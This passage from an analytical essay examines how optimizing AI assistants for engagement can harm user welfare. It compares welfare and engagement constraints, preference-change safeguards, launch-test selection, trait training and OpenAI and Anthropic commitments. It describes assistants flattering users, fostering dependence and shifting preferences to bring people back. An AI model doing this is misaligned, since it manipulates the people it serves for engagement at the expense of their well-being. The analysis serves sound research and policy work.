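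Studies lasting a year are less conclusive, because the researchers did not control how people used AI. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and shared more about themselves with them. Those who kept up heavy social use of chatbots spent less time with other people and had slightly lower well-being. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so loneliness could be driving the chatbot use. Also, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, so at least some users could quit.

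*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 people a year after a five-week experiment. The experiment had increased attachment to AI but not self-reported dependence. A year later, people who had been more motivated to use AI, for whatever reason, reported more problematic use, such as trouble controlling it. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often people used it. The researchers measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so some participants may have had the problem all along.

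By contrast, a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), found no significant effect on people's social health after 21 days with a companion chatbot. The control group played word games, which were more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks later, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

### Keeping the judge honest

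A company could record what people want before they start using the assistant and judge later versions by those wants. This would catch the man's change of mind between March and June, but it would also count the reader's new taste for difficult novels as a harm. It is also too late to do this for people who already use an assistant.

Comparing users with similar people who don't have the assistant, or who stay on an old version, accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. This comparison can show that a new version shifts what people want, as the Kirk trial did, but not whether the shift is good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit both the total shift relative to a baseline policy and the size of any single step. These limits could stop a version that changes people quickly before anyone understands the effects. But they would restrict a good tutor as much as a flatterer,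 and the company would need to measure preferences precisely enough to enforce them.

A third approach gives the assistant no credit for rewards it gets by changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) scores each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would under a default action. If the default leaves the man unchanged, the method rates both nights by the preferences he started with, so constant reassurance scores −4 instead of 3 and ranks below urging.

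This removes the assistant's incentive to change the user, but he can still change as a side effect. If his earlier self rated reassurance at 1.5, the assistant would reassure him because of that rating alone, and he would come to depend on it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if unintended effects on the user are unlikely to be bad, which is doubtful for an assistant trained to be engaging. Experiments can't identify the scores the method needs beyond a single step, so the company would have to rely on a model of how people change.

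The remaining option is to ask for consent. Someone who wants to learn Spanish, exercise more or stop seeking reassurance can agree to the change in advance, and the company can check afterwards whether they are glad they changed. Requiring approval both before and after is much less strict than having to satisfy every person the user could become, and it would allow most teaching. It would rule out constant reassurance, because the man would have refused it beforehand.

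Consent works less well for changes nobody planned, since people can't agree to what they don't foresee. It also doesn't settle what to do when someone changes their mind. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The company could let people set a waiting period for undoing such instructions, like the delay on app limits in the Allcott experiment.

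None of these repairs is enough alone, but a company could combine two of them by getting consent for the changes it intends and using a comparison group to look for unintended ones. It could also ask factual questions whose answers depend less on the user's standards, such as whether the man has talked to his girlfriend or how much time he spends with friends. The company would still have to decide which facts matter.

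### Teachers and friends

Teachers, therapists and friends change what people want too, often without asking, and few people would want a life without that influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that changing people is often the whole point of an educational or therapeutic assistant, and that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

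The comparison is a good argument against forbidding all influence, but it is less reassuring about an assistant trained for engagement. Friends have other things to do and get tired of the same question, so the man could hardly ask one of them every night for months. A friend also doesn't search through many possible replies for the ones that bring him back, as training for engagement does. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test separates the cases fairly well. A good teacher would teach the same way even if the teacher didn't benefit from pupils' new interests, whereas the recommender in their paper showed people articles they disliked only because of the clicks that came later.

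Some human helpers have the same incentives as the assistant. A tutor paid by the hour earns more when a pupil feels unable to manage alone, and the pupil may still be perfectly satisfied. Parents can protect against this by looking at exam results, because someone else sets and marks the exam.

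## Does engagement need to be in the objective at all?

Paying a tutor for exam results instead of by the hour would remove the incentive to keep pupils dependent. A company could do something similar by leaving engagement out of its assistant's training objective. It could train for user benefit and only monitor engagement, or maximize welfare while keeping use above a minimum. It could also keep its main product unchanged and offer a separate mode trained for well-being.

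### Swapping the objective and the constraint

In the example with concise, warm and flattering replies, a welfare floor of 0.5 led to 87.5% warm and 12.5% flattering replies, with engagement of 1.475. A company that maximized welfare alone would always choose concise replies. Welfare would rise to 0.8, but engagement would fall by about a third, to 1.0.

To limit that loss, the company could swap the objective and the constraint:

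maximize W(π) subject to G(π) ≥ κ

κ is the lowest engagement the company will accept. If κ is 1.475, the solution is the same mix of warm and flattering replies as before. Both problems select a policy from the same Pareto front, so with the right minimum, either can produce the other's solution. Their solutions differ when circumstances change and the company retrains the assistant without changing the minimum. The numbers in the table are invented, and "welfare" means true welfare throughout.

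| Change | Welfare floor of 0.5: engagement | Welfare | Engagement floor of 1.475: engagement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.475 | 0.5 | 1.475 | 0.5 |
| A new feature adds 0.4 to every style's engagement | 1.875 | 0.5 | 1.475 | 0.76 |
| A competitor takes 0.4 from every style's engagement | 1.075 | 0.5 | 1.475 | −0.03 |
| Users rate flattering replies 0.5, though their true welfare is −0.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.475 | 0.33 |

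With a welfare floor, the company keeps all the gains from the new feature and bears all the losses to the competitor, while an engagement floor passes both to users. The engagement floor also limits the damage from the faulty ratings, because the company stops seeking more engagement once it reaches the floor. But when the competitor arrives, the assistant has to flatter users 79% of the time to meet the floor, which leaves them slightly worse off than if they had no assistant.

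A company could set both floors. After the competitor arrived, no mix of the three styles would meet both, and managers would have to decide which floor to lower.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's public position is closest to training for benefit and monitoring engagement. In its August 2025 post on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that the product is useful enough to come back to. It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI has introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which could serve as the test for impulsive use that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest for social media.

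OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains a more formal commitment. In the October 2025 version, a rule called "No other objectives" forbids the assistant to pursue goals beyond its instructions, including revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money and mostly needs quick coding hints is considering upgrading from the free plan, and the assistant should explain that the free plan may be enough. Developers and users can't override the rule. It doesn't mention time spent, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it more broadly, as a commitment about the company's intention to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

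The 2025 rule is about what the assistant tries to do, so an assistant can follow it and still have habits that raise revenue, if training favored those habits. The 2026 description also covers training, but it excludes only time that doesn't benefit the user, so OpenAI could train for longer conversations as long as it judged them beneficial. That comes close to optimizing engagement under a welfare constraint.

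In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a new passage that criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". That criticism applies more directly to the man with the nightly question than a ban on upselling does.

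Advertising makes the commitment harder to keep, because each additional visit is another chance to show an ad. Banning product promotion in replies would not remove the company's incentive to increase visits.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, takes a stricter line on engagement. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled. It also says that commercial success funds Anthropic's research and gives it influence over the industry, so the company has its own reasons to want people to return. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Retention figures alone couldn't show whether Claude meets this standard for engagement, because they don't record why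 people return.

### Choosing a version is also optimization

If a company trains only for user benefit but releases whichever of five versions has the best retention, it is still selecting for engagement. Over many releases, changes that bring people back accumulate, whatever the engineers intended them to do.

The process also resembles a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a reward of 1 strengthens whatever the model just did and a reward of 0 changes nothing. Here the launch test provides the reward, and the company keeps or discards each update as a whole. Such tests are standard for consumer software, and in September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes tools for running them.

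Selection provides far less information than training. Choosing one of five versions each month provides at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits per choice, or about 28 bits a year. A reinforcement learning run with 2,000 steps and 1,000 scored replies per step uses two million scores. Even if each score provided only one bit, the run would provide about 70,000 times as much information as a year of selection. Selection can therefore pick a version that has already learned a detailed strategy, such as giving bad advice only to the 2% of users who reward it, but it provides too little information to produce one.

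But a few bits can raise retention considerably. Suppose 60% of users return each week, and the versions that engineers produce vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The table shows how much higher retention is for the best version than for the average one.

| Versions tested per release | Lead in standard deviations | Gain per release | Gain after 12 releases |
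|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 points | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 points | 9.0 points |

With five versions a month, return visits would rise by 5% in about nine months. The last column assumes that each month's versions start from the previous winner and vary as much as the earlier ones did. That is probably too generous, since easy improvements run out. Measurement error is a smaller problem, because a test with a million users per version has a standard error of about 0.05 points.

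The effect on welfare depends on how the two outcomes go together. Suppose the versions' effects on welfare have a standard deviation of 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation among users, and correlate at −0.3 with their effects on retention. Choosing the best of five by retention then lowers welfare by:

0.3 × 1.16 × 0.03 ≈ 0.01 per release

Over a year, welfare would fall by a total of about 0.13 standard deviations. To detect a drop of 0.01 from one version to the next, a trial would need nearly 40,000 users per version, even if it surveyed them both before and after the change. If the correlation between engagement and welfare were +0.3, the same process would raise welfare by 0.13. Companies could estimate this correlation from past tests, but none appears to have published it.

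These figures may understate the pressure, because engineers don't produce versions at random. If they know retention decides launches, they will look for changes that raise it. Some of these will make the assistant more useful. Others might make it offer a follow-up question after a complete answer, or teach a student a little less per session so that the student has to come back. A company could test for such behavior before release.

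### Are return visits fair evidence?

In its defense, OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people who find ChatGPT helpful will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing. This seems right for most uses. Someone who gets broken code or a bad recipe can try a competing assistant within a minute, and people are less likely to come back out of politeness than to give a polite thumbs-up. In the Khambatta experiment, people were also slightly more willing to reuse a service that gave them what they ideally wanted to read.

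The defense is weaker for personal conversations. In the Cheng experiments, flattery made people more likely to say they would return and less willing to repair a relationship. HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and soon withdrew, also did well on daily returns in testing. Retention and welfare could therefore move together across all conversations but in opposite directions in the small share about relationships. A company could check by separating visits by purpose, since a total count treats a student who returns with problems from the next chapter the same as a man who returns with the same question for the fortieth time.

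Falling retention is also ambiguous. If an assistant persuades the man to talk to his girlfriend, he will use it less. If the company automatically blocks any version that lowers retention, it has set an engagement floor, even if it calls this monitoring. To avoid that, it would have to investigate why people stopped coming back and be willing to release the version anyway.

A company probably can't ignore engagement altogether, because it might not notice if its product became useless. But it can select for engagement less strongly. Suppose it tests five versions, rejects only the one with the worst retention, and chooses among the other four for unrelated reasons. The expected gain in retention is then 0.29 standard deviations, a quarter of the 1.16 it would expect from choosing the version with the best retention, and it would still catch the worst failures.

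### Training for concern directly

An assistant trained to benefit users needs a reward that reflects that benefit. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at OpenAI that rewarded good conduct toward people rather than later effects on their lives. They chose fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and protecting people's agency, partly because they think alignment shouldn't be reduced to short-term user satisfaction. A language model then wrote difficult conversations to test these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and education, and wrote criteria for judging each reply.

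These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard data. A comparison model was trained on standard data alone, with the same computing power.

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Standard data only | With 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations testing the traits | 0.406 | 0.607 |
| Mental health assistance, first test | 0.385 | 0.479 |
| Mental health assistance, second test | 0.463 | 0.519 |
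| Handling of problematic emotional reliance | 0.825 | 1.000 |

The model with trait data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams had built independently, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Another model, whose trait data contained no health or science conversations, still improved on health evaluations, so the gains didn't come only from training on similar questions.

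This suggests that a company could teach an assistant to show concern for its users with a small share of its training data and no month-long surveys. But the evaluations score only replies, so, like the behavioral markers that Anderson and colleagues propose, they need further evidence linking good replies to better lives. An assistant could handle emotional reliance perfectly in a test conversation and still bring the man back every night. That test also can't detect further improvement, because 1.000 is already a perfect score.

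A company would also want to know whether this concern would survive later training for engagement. In the closest evidence, the trait-trained model was trained further on bad medical advice and lost less of its good behavior than a comparison model did, especially outside medicine. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance could have come from reinforcement learning in general. Engagement training might also be harder to resist than training on obviously bad advice, because each step can look like ordinary friendliness.

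### A separate mode for well-being

Anderson and colleagues would not change the default assistant. They consider immediate preference a reasonable target for coding or summarizing, but ask each provider to offer at least one widely accessible, optional mode designed for long-term well-being. In this mode, the user would pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it briefly explains why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it.

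In this mode, the assistant would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or signs of lost sleep. If the man kept asking his question, the assistant might slow down, point out the repetition and offer to switch roles. It would suggest outside support only if gentler steps failed. Providers would have to disclose what each mode is optimized for and repeat the same tests after major updates.

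Anderson and colleagues respond to four objections. One is that people like the assistants that preference training produces and would find a well-being assistant intrusive. Making the well-being mode optional answers this, but people who never open the settings would still get the default. Another objection is that measurement would be noisy and invasive, so they propose collecting only a little data, from volunteers.

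Another objection is that companies could deal with these problems through product features, such as OpenAI's break reminders, which are faster to change than training. Anderson and colleagues reply that if the model has learned to seek approval, these features will keep working against that tendency, and later optimization may gradually remove them. That seems plausible, since any reminder that got people to leave would do worse in a launch test based on retention.

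The remaining objection is paternalism, because any definition of well-being involves contested values and a coach can become coercive. The proposed safeguards are that users choose the mode, hear the reasons for any disagreement and can leave whenever they like. Defaults and labels can still steer people, so the proposal calls for auditors to examine those too.

Letting people leave the mode also makes it less effective. The man might choose the coach in the morning and switch to the concierge at midnight, when he most wants reassurance. A delay before the switch would help him keep to his morning choice, but it would be more paternalistic. Letting people decide in advance whether to have this delay seems a fair compromise.

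A separate mode could also help a company learn how its default assistant affects users. Volunteers probably differ from other users, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Instead, the company could invite a random half of users to try the mode and survey both halves, including those who declined. If 10% of those invited accepted and the mode raised their welfare by 0.28 standard deviations, the average difference between the halves would be 0.028 standard deviations. With surveys before and after, the company would need about 5,600 respondents in each half to detect it.

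### Who should set the threshold?

A company can be paternalistic in how it trains an assistant even if it doesn't want the assistant to be paternalistic with users. In Mowshowitz's excerpts from the 2026 Spec, the assistant may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's actual decision. A welfare threshold leaves less room for this restraint because the company has to settle the trade-off between engagement and welfare before the conversation begins.

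OpenAI doesn't want to judge such questions broadly. In its 2026 account of the Spec, it argues that training models to obey or disobey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But companies can't avoid assumptions about what is good for people. In the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and self-actualization. Anthropic's Amanda Askell thinks people agree on quite a lot. In Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), she says that people dislike being manipulated and like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". These preferences rule out deceiving the man, but they don't settle how often the assistant should reassure him.

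The company is the obvious choice to set the welfare threshold because it has the data and controls the training, but it also gains the most from a low threshold or a survey that's easy to pass. Users know their own lives better, but they can't easily see harm that builds up over months, and a user doesn't speak for a partner who is also affected.

A regulator could require every company to meet the same welfare threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't lose users to careless ones. But governments are slow to revise rules, and many people would reasonably object to a government deciding what makes a private conversation good for them. A less intrusive rule would require companies to publish their own thresholds, how they measure welfare and whether they meet those thresholds.

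An outside panel could make the judgment with less financial interest in the answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that choosing the values for AI requires deliberation across society. OpenAI has announced an advisory group with experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction, and Anthropic consults philosophers, clergy, lawyers, writers and psychologists about documents like its constitution. But a company can ignore advice, so a panel would need the power to reject a change in the threshold or the welfare measure, and its members shouldn't depend on the company for reappointment.

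The most workable arrangement is probably to divide the decision between a panel and users. The panel could set a minimum close to "no worse off than without the product", which requires less agreement about what makes a good life than any higher standard. It would still have to choose how to measure welfare and decide which groups need their own minimum. Users could then choose stricter protection for themselves, with a waiting period before they could remove it.
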